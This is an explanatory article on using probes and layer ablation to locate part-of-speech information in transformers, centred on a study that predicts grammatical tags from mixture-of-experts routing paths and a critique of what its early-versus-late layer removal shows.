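# Removing early or late transformer layers from a probe's input to locate linguistic information

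## Layers, probes and what it means to remove a layer

A transformer is a neural network that represents each word of a text as a list of numbers and revises those lists in a series of similar steps, called layers. Almost all large language models are transformers. Their internal numbers encode a good deal of grammar, though nobody programs it in, and researchers have long tried to find out which layers encode it. One method is to train a small classifier to predict a grammatical property, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, from the numbers of all the layers together. The researchers then withhold the first or last few layers, train the classifier again and measure how far its accuracy falls.

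Antoine, Béchet and Langlais (2024), in *Part-Of-Speech Sensitivity of Routers in Mixture of Experts Models*, applied the procedure to six language models whose layers contain many small sub-networks, called experts, only a few of which process any given word. Their classifier guessed a word's grammatical category from the list of experts that had processed it. In three of the six models, withholding the first layers hurt accuracy more than withholding the last, and they took this to suggest that the earlier layers of those models contain "more token-characterizing information". Whether this inference holds depends on how much of what an early layer computes is preserved in later layers, what information is needed to guess a word's grammatical category, and what exactly the researchers removed.

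### One word through twelve layers

For example, GPT-2 Small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The last word of *hand me that book* is a single token. The model first replaces *book* with its embedding, a stored vector of 768 numbers, and adds information about its position in the text. At this stage, the noun *book* and the verb *book* have the same embedding.

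Each layer then computes two things to add to this vector. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Transformers*, a chapter of their textbook on language processing, describe the first, attention, as at heart a weighted sum over the token itself and the tokens before it:

$$a_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

Here $v_j$ is a vector that the layer computes from token $j$, and the weight $\alpha_{ij}$ comes from comparing tokens $i$ and $j$. The layer computes several such sums in parallel, with different weights, and combines them. The second component, the feed-forward network, transforms the vector at each position separately, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) explains. So the word *that*, or anything else in the context that marks *book* as a noun here, can affect the vector for *book* only through attention.

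The vector that represents a token after a given layer is its hidden state. If $h^{(0)}$ is the embedding (layer 0, before any layer has run), and $a^{(\ell)}$ and $m^{(\ell)}$ are the outputs of attention and of the feed-forward network in layer $\ell$, then for each token

$$h^{(\ell)} = h^{(\ell-1)} + a^{(\ell)} + m^{(\ell)}$$

This is the update rule that *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) sets out, with the rescaling steps folded into the two outputs. Applied twelve times, it gives

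$$h^{(12)} = h^{(0)} + \sum_{\ell=1}^{12} \left( a^{(\ell)} + m^{(\ell)} \right)$$

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and makes it central to its account of transformers. Each layer adds to the vector rather than replacing it, so the hidden state after layer 9 is the embedding plus the contributions of layers 1 to 9.

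A later layer can cancel what an earlier layer added by adding its negative, so *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* goes too far in concluding that the additive structure preserves information. Elhage and colleagues make the more careful claim that information persists unless another layer deletes it, and they saw hints that some components do delete it.

Information can also stay in the sum but become harder to extract. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) trained classifiers at every layer of 25 models, including GPT-2 Small, to recover a word's base form (*walk* from *walked*) and its inflection (past tense). For English, the simplest classifiers recovered the inflection with an accuracy near 0.9 or above at every layer. Their accuracy on the base form started between 0.8 and 1.0 and fell with depth. In Turkish, base-form accuracy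 fell from 0.95 to 0.25.

GPT-2 Small processes text from left to right, so in *Book that flight* the hidden state of the first word does not depend on the later words at any layer. A classifier that receives only this hidden state cannot determine whether *Book* is a verb or a noun; it can only predict the more likely one. BERT Base, which also has 12 layers, does not have this limitation because its attention runs in both directions. The plain sum in the equations above is also a convention that some recent designs abandon. In *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026), each component learns which earlier outputs to draw on, so those equations no longer describe what reaches a late layer.

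### Why the word alone gives away most tags

Part-of-speech (POS) tagging labels each word in a text with its grammatical category in that sentence. The widely used Universal Dependencies scheme has 17 tags, including noun, verb, adjective and punctuation. A dictionary isn't enough for the task because some words are ambiguous. For example, *book* is a verb in *book that flight* and a noun in *hand me that book*. *Sequence Labeling for Parts of Speech and Named Entities* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) reports that about 85 to 86 percent of the distinct words in two standard English corpora have only one tag. But the ambiguous words are common ones, such as *that*, *down* and *back* (which can take six tags), and they make up 55 to 67 percent of running text.

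Context matters less than those figures suggest, because most ambiguous words have one tag much more often than any other. The word *a* can be the name of a letter, but it is nearly always an article. A program that gives every word its most common tag in the training data, regardless of context, gets about 92 percent of the tags right on *Wall Street Journal* text. People and the best taggers reach about 97 percent.

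Syntax can therefore add only about five percentage points of tagging accuracy beyond what is available from knowing which word is at each position. The embedding already supplies the word's identity before the first layer runs. A classifier that predicts tags well from a layer's signals may therefore have picked up grammar in context, or it may have recognised the word.

In *Everyone Was Right*, Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026) separated information about which word a hidden state represents from information about how that word is used. They took 78 English word forms that occur as both noun and verb, such as *walk*, and averaged each form's hidden states separately over its noun uses and its verb uses. They then split these averages into a part that belongs to the word, a part that all nouns or all verbs share, and a remainder specific to the pairing, such as *walk* as a verb. In all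 six models they tested, the remainder accounted for less than 1 percent of the variation among the averages at layer 0 and for roughly 10 to 25 percent at the deepest layer. The shared noun/verb part also grew with depth but stayed below 8 percent, and the part belonging to the word was by far the largest throughout. Hidden states therefore gain information about how a word is used in its sentence, in addition to the large amount they already hold in early layers about which word it is, so "part-of-speech information" may differ between an early layer and a late one.

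### Training and testing a probe

A probe is a classifier that predicts a property from a model's internal signals. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes a model $f$ that turns a text $x$ into intermediate signals $f_\ell(x)$ at layer $\ell$, and a probe $g$ that maps those signals to a property $z$, which here is the POS tag. The researcher runs GPT-2 Small on sentences that people have already tagged and stores each token's hidden state with its correct tag. The researcher then trains the probe on some of these pairs, keeping the model's weights frozen, and measures the probe's accuracy on the rest.

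The simplest probe is linear: it computes a score for each tag as a weighted sum of the 768 numbers and picks the highest. With 17 tags that takes 768 × 17 = 13,056 weights. A multilayer probe puts an intermediate step between input and scores. The one that Li and Subramani used has the form

$$\hat{Y} = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\mathrm{ReLU}(X W_1)\, W_2\right)$$

where $X$ holds the hidden states, ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and softmax turns scores into probabilities. Its intermediate step has 64 units, so on GPT-2 Small with 17 tags it would need about 50,000 weights.

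Researchers disagree about whether to use a linear probe or a more powerful one. A linear probe succeeds only if the property is present in the signals in a fairly direct form. A more powerful probe may compute the property from raw material that the model never combined in that way, so its success may reflect the probe rather than the model. Pimentel and colleagues, whose argument Belinkov reports, hold that researchers should use the most powerful probe available to get the best estimate of the information present. The disagreement is partly about what researchers want to measure. A probe measures usable information, which is the information that probes of its kind can extract, and a different kind can give a different answer. In Li and Subramani's comparison, the multilayer probes were slightly more accurate on base forms, but they also did relatively better on randomly assigned control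 labels, which a probe can only memorise.

A probe's accuracy is also hard to interpret without a comparison. Belinkov gives the hypothetical example of a probe that scores 87.8. For POS tags on newspaper text, that would be poor, about four points below the look-up program that uses only the word itself. Other possible baselines are always choosing the most common tag overall and training a probe on the same network with random weights, which does surprisingly well in some studies. A tagger trained specially for the task shows how high a score can go.

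Differences between probe scores also need to be compared with the baseline. Suppose a probe on all 12 layers scores 97 percent, a probe on some of them scores 94, and the word alone is enough to score 92. The three-point drop is more than half of the five points that the full set of layers adds to the baseline.

The researcher trains the probe after the model and separately from it, so high accuracy shows that the tag can be predicted from the hidden states, but not that GPT-2 Small uses the tag when it predicts the next word. No baseline comparison can settle whether it does.

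### Three ways to remove a layer

Researchers speak of taking out early or late layers, or the information in them, for experiments that differ in what they change.

| Operation | What changes | Does anyone train a new classifier? | Question that the drop answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model ablation | The running model: some layers or components no longer contribute | Only if a probe, and not the model's own output, is the measure | How much does the model's performance depend on what those layers compute? |
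| Erasure | The hidden states at chosen layers, which lose one property; every layer still runs | Yes, to find what to delete, and again to check that it is gone | How much does the model's performance depend on that property, in the form the probes could read? |
| Input ablation | The probe's input; the model runs as before | Yes, for every set of layers | How much worse does this kind of probe predict the property without those layers' signals? |

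In a model ablation of the first four layers of GPT-2 Small, the researcher bypasses those layers, so layer 5 receives the bare embedding instead of the hidden state it received throughout training. Every later hidden state changes, and next-word predictions will probably get worse. Some of that damage reflects the loss of what layers 1 to 4 do, but some may arise only because layer 5 now has an input unlike any it had in training. The drop in performance alone does not separate the two effects. Bau Lab's *Tutorial*, a course page on interpretability methods, lists ablation among the direct interventions and notes the practical drawback that testing every component takes many runs of the model. A trained probe needs no such search, which is part of its appeal.

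Erasure leaves the four layers in place and edits their product. In the version that Elazar and colleagues devised, as Belinkov describes it, the researcher trains a linear probe for the tag, finds the directions in the 768-dimensional space along which that probe tells the tags apart, and flattens the hidden states along them. For a single direction, given by a vector $w$ of length one, the edited state is

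$$h' = h - (w^\top h)\, w$$

A new linear probe may still detect the tag along other directions, so the researcher repeats the step. The researcher then runs the rest of the model on the edited states and measures how much its word predictions worsen. Elazar and colleagues found that properties that probes detect very accurately do not always matter much to those predictions.

How much information an edit appears to have erased depends on the probe used to check it. Houghton and colleagues took the deepest hidden states of two models and removed the single direction that separates nouns from verbs on average across all the words they studied. They then trained a new linear probe for each word to distinguish its noun uses from its verb uses. These probes scored 0.90 in one model and 0.94 in the other, where chance is 0.50, because each word still had its own noun-verb difference after the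 shared direction was removed.

Input ablation interferes least with the model because it removes layers only from the probe's input. GPT-2 Small runs normally, and the researcher concatenates its 12 hidden states for a token into 12 × 768 = 9,216 numbers for the probe. Removing the first four layers leaves 6,144 numbers, from layers 5 to 12, and the researcher trains a new probe on those. Retraining is essential because an old probe that relied on layer 2 would fail without that layer, even if layer 7 held the same information. A new probe can learn to use layer 7 instead.

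When the probe's input is hidden states, removing early layers has a different effect from removing late ones. The hidden states of layers 1 to 8 contain nothing that layers 9 to 12 computed, so if a probe does as well without the last four layers, the first eight are enough for it. But the hidden states of layers 5 to 12 still include the embedding and the contributions of layers 1 to 4, except for whatever later layers have cancelled, because the residual stream is a sum. Removing the first four hidden states therefore leaves most of the early layers' work in the input, and one should expect only a small drop in performance even if those layers did nearly everything.

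The same asymmetry determines when input ablation and model ablation differ. Removing layers 9 to 12 from the running model leaves hidden states 1 to 8 unchanged, so a probe trained on those eight would score the same in both experiments. But removing layers 1 to 4 changes all the remaining hidden states.

Antoine and colleagues left their six models unchanged and trained new classifiers on the expert choices from the remaining layers, so theirs is an input ablation. These choices carry much less information than a hidden state. The model computes each choice from the running sum, but a record of which experts processed a token at layers 5 to 12 does not contain that sum. The record reflects early information only to the extent that it still affects the later choices, so removing the early layers can more easily cause a large drop in classifier performance than it would with hidden states.

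## Removing the first or last layers from expert-routing paths

The models in this experiment differ from GPT-2 Small in their feed-forward networks. In GPT-2 Small, every token passes through the whole feed-forward network of each layer. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model replaces that network with several smaller ones, called experts, and a router that sends each token to only a few of them. Attention works the same way in both. Mixtral-8x7B, which Mistral AI released in 2023, has 46.7 billion parameters but uses only about 13 billion of them on any one token, so it needs far less computation per token than its size suggests.

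Developers split the network into experts to save computation, without assigning each expert a subject. Any specialization, such as one expert receiving most of the commas, is a by-product of training. Antoine and colleagues investigated whether routers divide tokens by grammatical category, and whether they do so at particular layers or throughout the model.

### How a router picks experts

The router in layer $\ell$ receives a vector $x$, which is usually the residual stream just after the layer's attention has added its output, $h^{(\ell-1)} + a^{(\ell)}$ in the notation above, with some rescaling. Because attention runs before the router, even the router in layer 1 receives an input that can include context as well as the embedding.

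The router multiplies $x$ by a matrix $W_r$ that has one row for each of the $N$ experts. This gives each expert a score, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$s = W_r\, x, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_j}}$$

Only the $k$ experts with the highest scores process the token. If $T$ is the set of those experts and $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$, the layer adds the following to the residual stream in place of the ordinary feed-forward output:

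$$y = \sum_{i \in T} p_i\, E_i(x)$$

Suppose a layer has four experts with scores 2, 1, 0 and −1, and $k$ is 2. The probabilities are about 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03, so only experts 1 and 2 run. Antoine and colleagues also give a variant that applies the softmax only to the $k$ highest scores, which makes the weights about 0.73 and 0.27. The variant changes how much each expert's output counts but not which experts run, and the experiment uses only which experts run.

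A record of which experts were selected omits their scores and everything they then compute. In the example, the record would be "1, 2" whether expert 2 scored far above expert 3 or only a thousandth of a point above it.

### The routing path as input to a probe

A token's routing path is the list of experts that processed it, layer by layer. Antoine and colleagues illustrate it with the word *humanities*, which a model may split into the tokens *human* and *ities*. In their example, *human* goes to experts 1 and 4 in the first layer and experts 8 and 3 in the second, while *ities* goes to experts 6 and 4 and then to 2 and 5. Mixtral has 32 layers and uses 2 of 8 experts in each, so a complete path has 64 numbers.

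That is a very small signal. Ignoring order, there are 28 ways to choose 2 experts out of 8, so the choices carry at most 4.8 bits per layer and 154 bits over all 32 layers. One hidden state of GPT-2 Small, at 16 bits for each of its 768 numbers, takes up 12,288 bits. But fewer than 18 bits are enough to identify any token in the 201,088-token vocabulary of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. In *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Nuriyev and Kulp (2026) gave a small neural network one token's expert choices from all 24 layers of that model, and it named the exact token 63.1 percent of the time.

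Antoine and colleagues flattened each path into a single vector $r$ and trained a classifier to predict the tag from it. The classifier apparently received the expert numbers themselves as quantities, since the reported length of $r$ for Mixtral is 64, and a yes-or-no entry for every expert would have required 8 × 32 = 256 entries. The numbering of experts is arbitrary, so expert 8 is not twice expert 4. The classifier has to learn to compensate for this, which may be harder with 64 experts than with 8.

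### Sentences, tags and classifier

Antoine and colleagues drew 5,000 English sentences at random from OntoNotes 5.0, a large corpus that linguists have annotated by hand. Mixtral's tokenizer splits these sentences into 116,379 tokens, or about 23 per sentence. They converted the corpus's tags to the Universal Dependencies scheme and ended up with 15 of its 17 categories. Auxiliary verbs and subordinating conjunctions are missing because the older tags do not separate them cleanly from other words. Nouns are the largest group at 18 percent of tokens, so a classifier that always predicted "noun" would reach an accuracy of 0.18. Verbs make up 15.5 percent of tokens and proper nouns 13.4 percent, while symbols and a leftover category for unclassifiable words have fewer than 100 tokens each.

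Each token takes the tag of the word it belongs to, so *human* and *ities* both count as nouns. This makes the classifier's task a little harder, because all six models process text from left to right. The routers process *human* without any information about *ities*, so the word could still be the adjective *human*.

Antoine and colleagues used scikit-learn's *MLPClassifier*, a standard multilayer network, with its default settings, except that they raised the limit on training rounds so that training could converge. The network has one hidden layer of 100 ReLU units, the same general form as the multilayer probe described earlier. With Mixtral's 64 input numbers and 15 output tags, it has 8,015 adjustable parameters, about one for every ten training tokens.

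Two thirds of the tokens went into the training set and one third into the test set, about 77,600 and 38,800 with Mixtral's tokenizer. Tokens were assigned individually, not by word or sentence, so a single word could have *human* in the training set and *ities* in the test set.

Besides Mixtral, the models were dbrx-base from Databricks, Phi-3.5-MoE from Microsoft, deepseek-moe-16b from DeepSeek, Qwen1.5-MoE from Alibaba, and OLMoE-1B-7B from the Allen Institute for AI. Antoine and colleagues loaded them all at a reduced precision of 8 bits per parameter. On Mixtral, they found that using higher precision or the instruction-tuned version barely changed which experts were chosen. This is reassuring for Phi-3.5-MoE, the only one of the six models they ran in an instruction-tuned version, but they report the check only for Mixtral.

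### How well the paths predict tags

Antoine and colleagues trained the classifier twice for each model: once on all $k$ experts per layer and once on only the highest-scoring expert.

| Model | Layers | Experts per token, of total | Numbers in full path | Accuracy, full path | Accuracy, top expert only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 32 | 2 of 16 | 64 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| dbrx-base | 40 | 4 of 16 | 160 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
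| Mixtral-8x7B | 32 | 2 of 8 | 64 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 24 | 4 of 60 | 96 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| deepseek-moe-16b | 28 | 6 of 64 | 168 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 16 | 8 of 64 | 128 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

These are high scores for such a thin record, and all of them are far above 0.18. The top expert alone supplies nearly everything that this classifier can use. For deepseek-moe, cutting the input from 168 numbers to 28 makes no difference at two decimal places. (That model also has two shared experts in each layer, but they process every token and so could not help to tell tokens apart.)

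The most-common-tag program is a more informative comparison. It scores 0.91 on this corpus, higher than any of the six models. Antoine and colleagues point out that the comparison favours the program, because it receives the word while their classifier receives only a path. They conclude that routers effectively capture syntactic information.

The scores don't establish that much, because a path that only identified most words could produce the same accuracy. Nuriyev and Kulp's result shows that paths can identify words quite well, at least in gpt-oss-20b. Antoine and colleagues cite earlier work on two MoE models, including OLMoE, in which the same token often went to the same expert regardless of context. Context may still contribute, but the overall accuracy can't show whether it does, because that accuracy never exceeds what is possible from the word alone.

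The errors fit this reading fairly well. With Phi-3.5-MoE, the classifier recognised 99 percent of punctuation tokens, 97 percent of coordinating conjunctions such as *and*, and 94 percent of determiners such as *the*. These categories have few members, and each member is frequent, so a classifier can learn the typical path of each one. It recognised only 65 percent of adjectives and mistook 16 percent of them for nouns. The gap is wider with the weaker models. With OLMoE, the classifier recognised 43 percent of adjectives and 28 percent of adverbs, against 95 percent of punctuation. Nouns are an exception. They are the most varied category, yet the classifier recognised 88 percent of them with Phi-3.5-MoE and 84 percent with OLMoE. This may be partly because "noun" is the best guess when a path is unfamiliar.

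Antoine and colleagues also plotted the paths in two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep similar items close together. Most categories formed visible clusters, and OLMoE's clusters overlapped more than those of the other models. The plots agree with the accuracies but are not independent evidence, because they come from the same paths. They also have the same ambiguity, since repeated occurrences of *the* would cluster whether or not a router responded to grammar.

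### How concentrated each category is

The same paper contains a second measurement that needs no classifier. For each layer and each category, Antoine and colleagues ranked the experts by how many tokens of that category they processed, took the top $k$, and calculated their share:

$$\mathrm{Spec}_{\mathrm{POS},\ell} = 100 \times \frac{T_{\mathrm{POS},\,\text{top-}k}}{T_{\mathrm{POS},\,\text{all}}}$$

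If a Mixtral layer spread determiners evenly across its eight experts, the two busiest would handle 25 percent of them. Their actual share averages 55 percent over the 32 layers and reaches 87 percent in one layer. Averaged over layers and 13 categories (excluding symbols and the leftover group), the busiest experts' share ranges from 39 percent for Qwen, where an even spread would give 6.7 percent, to 52 percent for dbrx, where it would give 25 percent. Punctuation is the most concentrated category in all six models.

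An even spread is a generous standard, though. If two experts in a layer took half of all tokens regardless of category, every category would score at least 50 and the layer would appear specialised when it was merely unbalanced. Antoine and colleagues have a further statistic that avoids this problem. It compares the mix of categories that each expert receives, $P_e$, with the mix in the corpus, $P$, by means of the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

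$$D(P_e \,\|\, P) = \sum_{t} P_e(t)\, \log \frac{P_e(t)}{P(t)}$$

This measure is zero for an expert that receives all categories in their normal proportions, however many tokens it receives. The averages range from 0.21 for dbrx to 0.73 for Qwen, so the experts differ in the categories they receive. Antoine and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to judge whether 0.21 is large, because the scale has no upper limit.

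Concentration in single experts is a poor guide to how well whole paths predict tags. OLMoE exceeds an even spread by 36 points, the widest margin of the six models, but has the lowest path accuracy. dbrx's experts deviate least from the corpus, but its path accuracy is the second highest. A tag can be easy to predict from the combination of choices over 40 layers even if no single choice is a strong predictor. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (2026), which cites the experiment, likewise interprets the path rather than the single expert.

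Each specialization score belongs to a particular layer, so the scores might have helped compare early and late layers. But Antoine and colleagues report only the average and maximum over layers, without naming the layer where the maximum occurs. They also print heat maps of the divergence for every expert at every layer, but draw no conclusion from them about depth. In the models that *Beyond Magnitude* (2026) covers, a score for syntactic specialization is low in the earliest layers and rises with depth, which is not what one would guess from the ablation.

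### Removing layers from either end

To find out which layers hold most of the information about tags, Antoine and colleagues trained further classifiers on shortened paths. They removed the expert choices of the first layers progressively, and separately did the same with the last layers. For Mixtral, the inputs at four points of the procedure would be these:

| Layers removed | Left after removal from the start | Left after removal from the end | Numbers in the input |
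|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 32 | 1 to 32 | 64 |
| 1 | 2 to 32 | 1 to 31 | 62 |
| 16 | 17 to 32 | 1 to 16 | 32 |
| 31 | 32 only | 1 only | 2 |

At each step they trained a new classifier on the remaining layers and measured its accuracy on the test tokens. If they removed one layer at a time until one was left, they trained 63 classifiers for Mixtral and 338 across the six models. For each model they plotted accuracy against the number of layers removed, with one curve for removing the first layers and one for removing the last. Both curves start at the same point, with no layers removed, and would end at an accuracy of about 0.18 if every layer were removed.

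At every point along the horizontal axis, the two classifiers have the same input size and the same number of parameters, so a larger input cannot explain a gap between the curves. With 16 of Mixtral's layers removed, the comparison is between the second half of the path and the first half.

In dbrx-base, deepseek-moe and Phi-3.5-MoE, removing the first layers lowered accuracy more than removing the last, so late expert choices predict a token's tag less accurately than an equal number of early ones. Antoine and colleagues suggested that the earlier layers of these models "contain more token-characterizing information".

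That phrase is appropriately broader than the original question, which was about part-of-speech information. In other models, a word's base form was harder to extract from the hidden states of deeper layers. If early expert choices likewise follow the word's identity more closely than late ones, they will predict the word's part-of-speech tag better even if no early layer has done any grammatical analysis.

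The word "contain" is harder to defend, because the classifiers had access only to each layer's expert choices. A late hidden state may hold a token's grammatical category in readable form while the router sorts tokens by something else, such as the topic or the word likely to come next. The late part of the path would then predict tags badly even though the layer still contained the information. The experiment directly supports only the claim that, in three models, early routers separate grammatical categories better than late ones, as far as this classifier can measure.

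It's also unclear what the three models have in common. Phi-3.5-MoE and Mixtral both have 32 layers and use two experts per token, but only Phi-3.5-MoE is on the list. Deepseek-moe is on the list and Qwen is not, although they are close in size and number of experts. Neither depth, number of experts, nor total number of parameters separates the two groups.

### What remains unreported

The ablation takes up one short paragraph and one figure. Neither the abstract nor the conclusion mentions its result, and Antoine and colleagues answer their question about layers and paths using the accuracy of complete paths. The preprint dates from 22 December 2024, and the eight-page paper appeared in January 2025 in the proceedings of COLING, a computational linguistics conference. The preprint includes no link to code for the experiment. Another group could repeat most of it, since the corpus, models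 and classifier are all available, but would have to draw a different random set of 5,000 sentences. *A linguistically-motivated evaluation methodology for unraveling model's abilities in reading comprehension tasks* (Antoine, Béchet and colleagues, 2025) is about what makes reading comprehension questions difficult and does not return to routing.

The most serious omission is the size of the effect. Antoine and colleagues give no numbers for the curves, and the accuracy axis has marks only at 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, so "greater impact" could mean a gap of two points or twenty. They also give only one verdict per model, without specifying how many layers have been removed when the gap appears, which would hide any crossing of the curves. For example, losing the first three layers might reduce accuracy more than losing the last three, while losing the first twenty reduces it less than losing the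 last twenty.

Chance variation could matter for an accuracy gap of one or two percentage points, but not for a gap of twenty. With 38,800 test tokens, the sampling error on an accuracy of 0.84 is only about 0.4 percentage points in either direction, if we treat the tokens as independent. Training adds its own variation, since scikit-learn by default starts each classifier from new random weights. Researchers usually train several times and report the spread, but Antoine and colleagues describe no repeated runs. The label "Mean accuracy" on the vertical axis of their figure may well come from scikit-learn's documentation, where it means the proportion of test examples that one classifier gets right, not an average over runs.

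Antoine and colleagues also don't specify whether they deleted the removed entries or set them to zero. This probably makes little difference to a newly trained classifier, since a column that is zero for every token cannot help it tell nouns from verbs. They don't say whether the curves come from full paths or from the top expert alone, either. This could matter more, since for dbrx and Qwen the two versions differ by three points before any layer is removed.

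Finally, the paper's figure includes curves for Mixtral, Qwen and OLMoE, but the text does not discuss them. In those models, the two ends may matter equally, the last layers may matter more, or the curves may cross. If the two ends matter equally in all three, the results would still suggest that early layers matter more, as they do in the other three models. If the last layers matter more in all three, the answer would depend on the model, and the results would not support a general conclusion about where transformers keep the information.

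## What a drop in accuracy measures

Antoine and colleagues plotted two curves for each model, and a little algebra is enough to work out what a gap between them depends on.

### Two drops and one difference

Suppose a model has $n$ layers, and let $A$ stand for the test accuracy of a probe trained on some set of them. Removing the first $k$ layers leaves a suffix, layers $k+1$ to $n$. Removing the last $k$ leaves a prefix, layers $1$ to $n-k$. The two drops are

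$$D_{\text{first}} = A(\text{all}) - A(\text{suffix}), \qquad D_{\text{last}} = A(\text{all}) - A(\text{prefix})$$

and subtracting one from the other gives

$$D_{\text{first}} - D_{\text{last}} = A(\text{prefix}) - A(\text{suffix})$$

The score on the full input cancels when we compare the two drops in accuracy. The probe's accuracy on complete paths from dbrx-base was 0.86. Suppose it scored 0.78 on the suffix, which lacks the first layers, and 0.84 on the prefix, which lacks the last (both figures are invented, since the real ones are unpublished). The drops are then 0.08 and 0.02. They differ by 0.06, which is also 0.84 minus 0.78. If a better probe had scored 0.90 on the complete paths and the same on the other two inputs, both drops would be 0.04 larger and the difference would still be 0.06. So "removing the first layers hurts more" means only that the probe does better on the prefix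 than on the suffix.

The overlap between the prefix and suffix depends on $k$. With $k = 10$ in dbrx's 40 layers, the prefix is layers 1 to 30 and the suffix is layers 11 to 40. Both include layers 11 to 30, so the gap compares what the first ten and last ten layers each add to the middle of the model. With $k = 20$ the two inputs are separate halves, and with $k = 39$ they are layer 1 and layer 40 alone. These comparisons can lead to different conclusions. Layer 40 might predict tags better than layer 1 on its own but add nothing to the middle layers, because they already contain all the information about tags that it provides.

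The gap is also a net figure. Out of every 100 test tokens, the prefix probe in the example gets 84 right and the suffix probe gets 78 right. Those 78 may all be among the 84. But the suffix probe could also get right all 16 tokens that the prefix probe misses, and miss 22 that the prefix probe gets right. The gap is 6 in both cases, but in the second case the late layers provide a good deal of information that the early ones lack.

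### The same comparison in bits

Accuracy registers only whether the probe's top guess is correct. Suppose a signal tells a probe that a word is a noun with probability 0.9 in half of all cases and 0.6 in the other half. The best guess is "noun" every time, so accuracy is 0.75 with or without the signal, although the signal is plainly informative. Information theory measures what accuracy misses here. The entropy of a tag $Y$ is the average uncertainty about it in bits, and the mutual information between $Y$ and a signal $X$ is the amount by which $X$ reduces that uncertainty:

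$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y) \log_2 p(y), \qquad I(Y;X) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$$

In the noun example, the signal carries about 0.09 bits. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) estimated an entropy of 3.61 bits for real tags in an English corpus with 16 tags. The remaining uncertainty was 0.64 bits when their probe received only the word's identity, and 0.23 bits when it received hidden states from a multilingual BERT.

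Now split a probe's input into an early part $E$ and a late part $L$. The chain rule of information theory says that the information in both parts together equals the information in one part plus whatever the other adds to it. Since either part can come first,

$$I(Y;E,L) = I(Y;L) + I(Y;E \mid L) = I(Y;E) + I(Y;L \mid E)$$

The term $I(Y;E \mid L)$ is what $E$ tells about the tag beyond what $L$ already tells, so it is exactly the information lost by removing $E$. Rearranging the two right-hand sides gives

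$$I(Y;E \mid L) - I(Y;L \mid E) = I(Y;E) - I(Y;L)$$

This is the accuracy identity in bits. The left side is the loss from removing the early part minus the loss from removing the late part. The right side is the information each part provides alone.

### Redundancy and joint coding

A single drop is harder to interpret than the difference between two. Suppose the label, $E$ and $L$ are each one bit. The label is a fair coin toss, so guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5, and the probe can learn any rule. In the last row of this table, $E$ is a coin toss unrelated to the label, and $L$ is 0 when $E$ matches the label and 1 when it doesn't. The label is then the exclusive-or of $E$ and $L$, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1.

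| Where the label is | $E$ and $L$ together | $E$ alone | $L$ alone | Drop without $E$ | Drop without $L$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only in $E$ | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Copied in both | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| In the exclusive-or of the two | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the second row, removing $E$ doesn't lower accuracy, even though $E$ contains the whole label, because $L$ contains it too. A small drop can therefore mean that the information is redundant. In the third row, removing $E$ reduces accuracy to chance even though $E$ alone doesn't help predict the label, so a large drop can reflect joint coding, where neither part is informative without the other. The first row is the only one where the drop matches the usual idea that the information is in one place.

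Drops therefore aren't shares of a total. They add up to 0 in the second row and 1.0 in the third, though the full input scores 0.5 above chance in both. In the dbrx example, the two drops add up to 0.10, but the full path beats the 0.18 accuracy of always guessing "noun" by 0.68. The probe can get most of that 0.68 from either part alone.

The difference between the drops is 0 in both the second and third rows, so a gap between curves doesn't distinguish copying from joint coding. The information $E$ provides by itself includes information only $E$ has and information $L$ duplicates. The loss from removing $E$ includes the information only $E$ has and the information available only from $E$ and $L$ together. Information theorists have not agreed on exact definitions of the duplicated and combined amounts, but neither affects the difference between the drops, which is the information unique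 to $E$ minus the information unique to $L$.

Hidden states are highly redundant, because the residual stream carries early contributions forward. Part-of-speech tags lend themselves to joint coding. In a hypothetical model, early expert choices might identify the word, while late choices indicate only whether it has its less usual tag in this sentence. The late choices would be nearly useless alone, since "less usual" means verb for one word and noun for another. A probe on the early choices would score about 0.92, like the program that always picks each word's most common tag. A probe on the late choices would stay close to 0.18, and a probe on both might reach 0.97. Removing the early layers would lower accuracy by 0.79 and removing the late ones by 0.05, even though only the late choices would separate *book* the noun from *book* the verb.

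Something similar may happen in real models. Houghton and colleagues found that, in the deepest hidden states, each word had its own noun-verb difference, which is easier to use if one knows the word.

In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) raise the same problem with the common practice of subtracting a word-only baseline's score from a hidden state's score. A hidden state that encoded only the tags that the word alone doesn't determine would score below the baseline, because such tags are rare. They instead give the probe the baseline and the hidden state together and measure the improvement over the baseline alone. If the early layers are the baseline, that improvement is the drop from removing the late layers. Researchers who run an input ablation should therefore report both drops and the full score, not only which drop is larger.

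### Why every layer holds the same Shannon information

The quantities above are Shannon information, which assumes an ideal observer who can work out anything that follows from a signal, however long it takes. Under this assumption, it no longer makes sense to ask where information is located in the hidden states.

The reason is the data-processing inequality: no computation on a signal can increase its Shannon information about anything else. A reversible computation can't decrease it either. Pimentel and colleagues applied this to BERT. They assumed that no two sentences produce the same hidden states, which seemed safe because sentences are countable and the space of vectors is not. The sentence can then be recovered from its hidden states, so they contain exactly as much information about tags as the sentence does.

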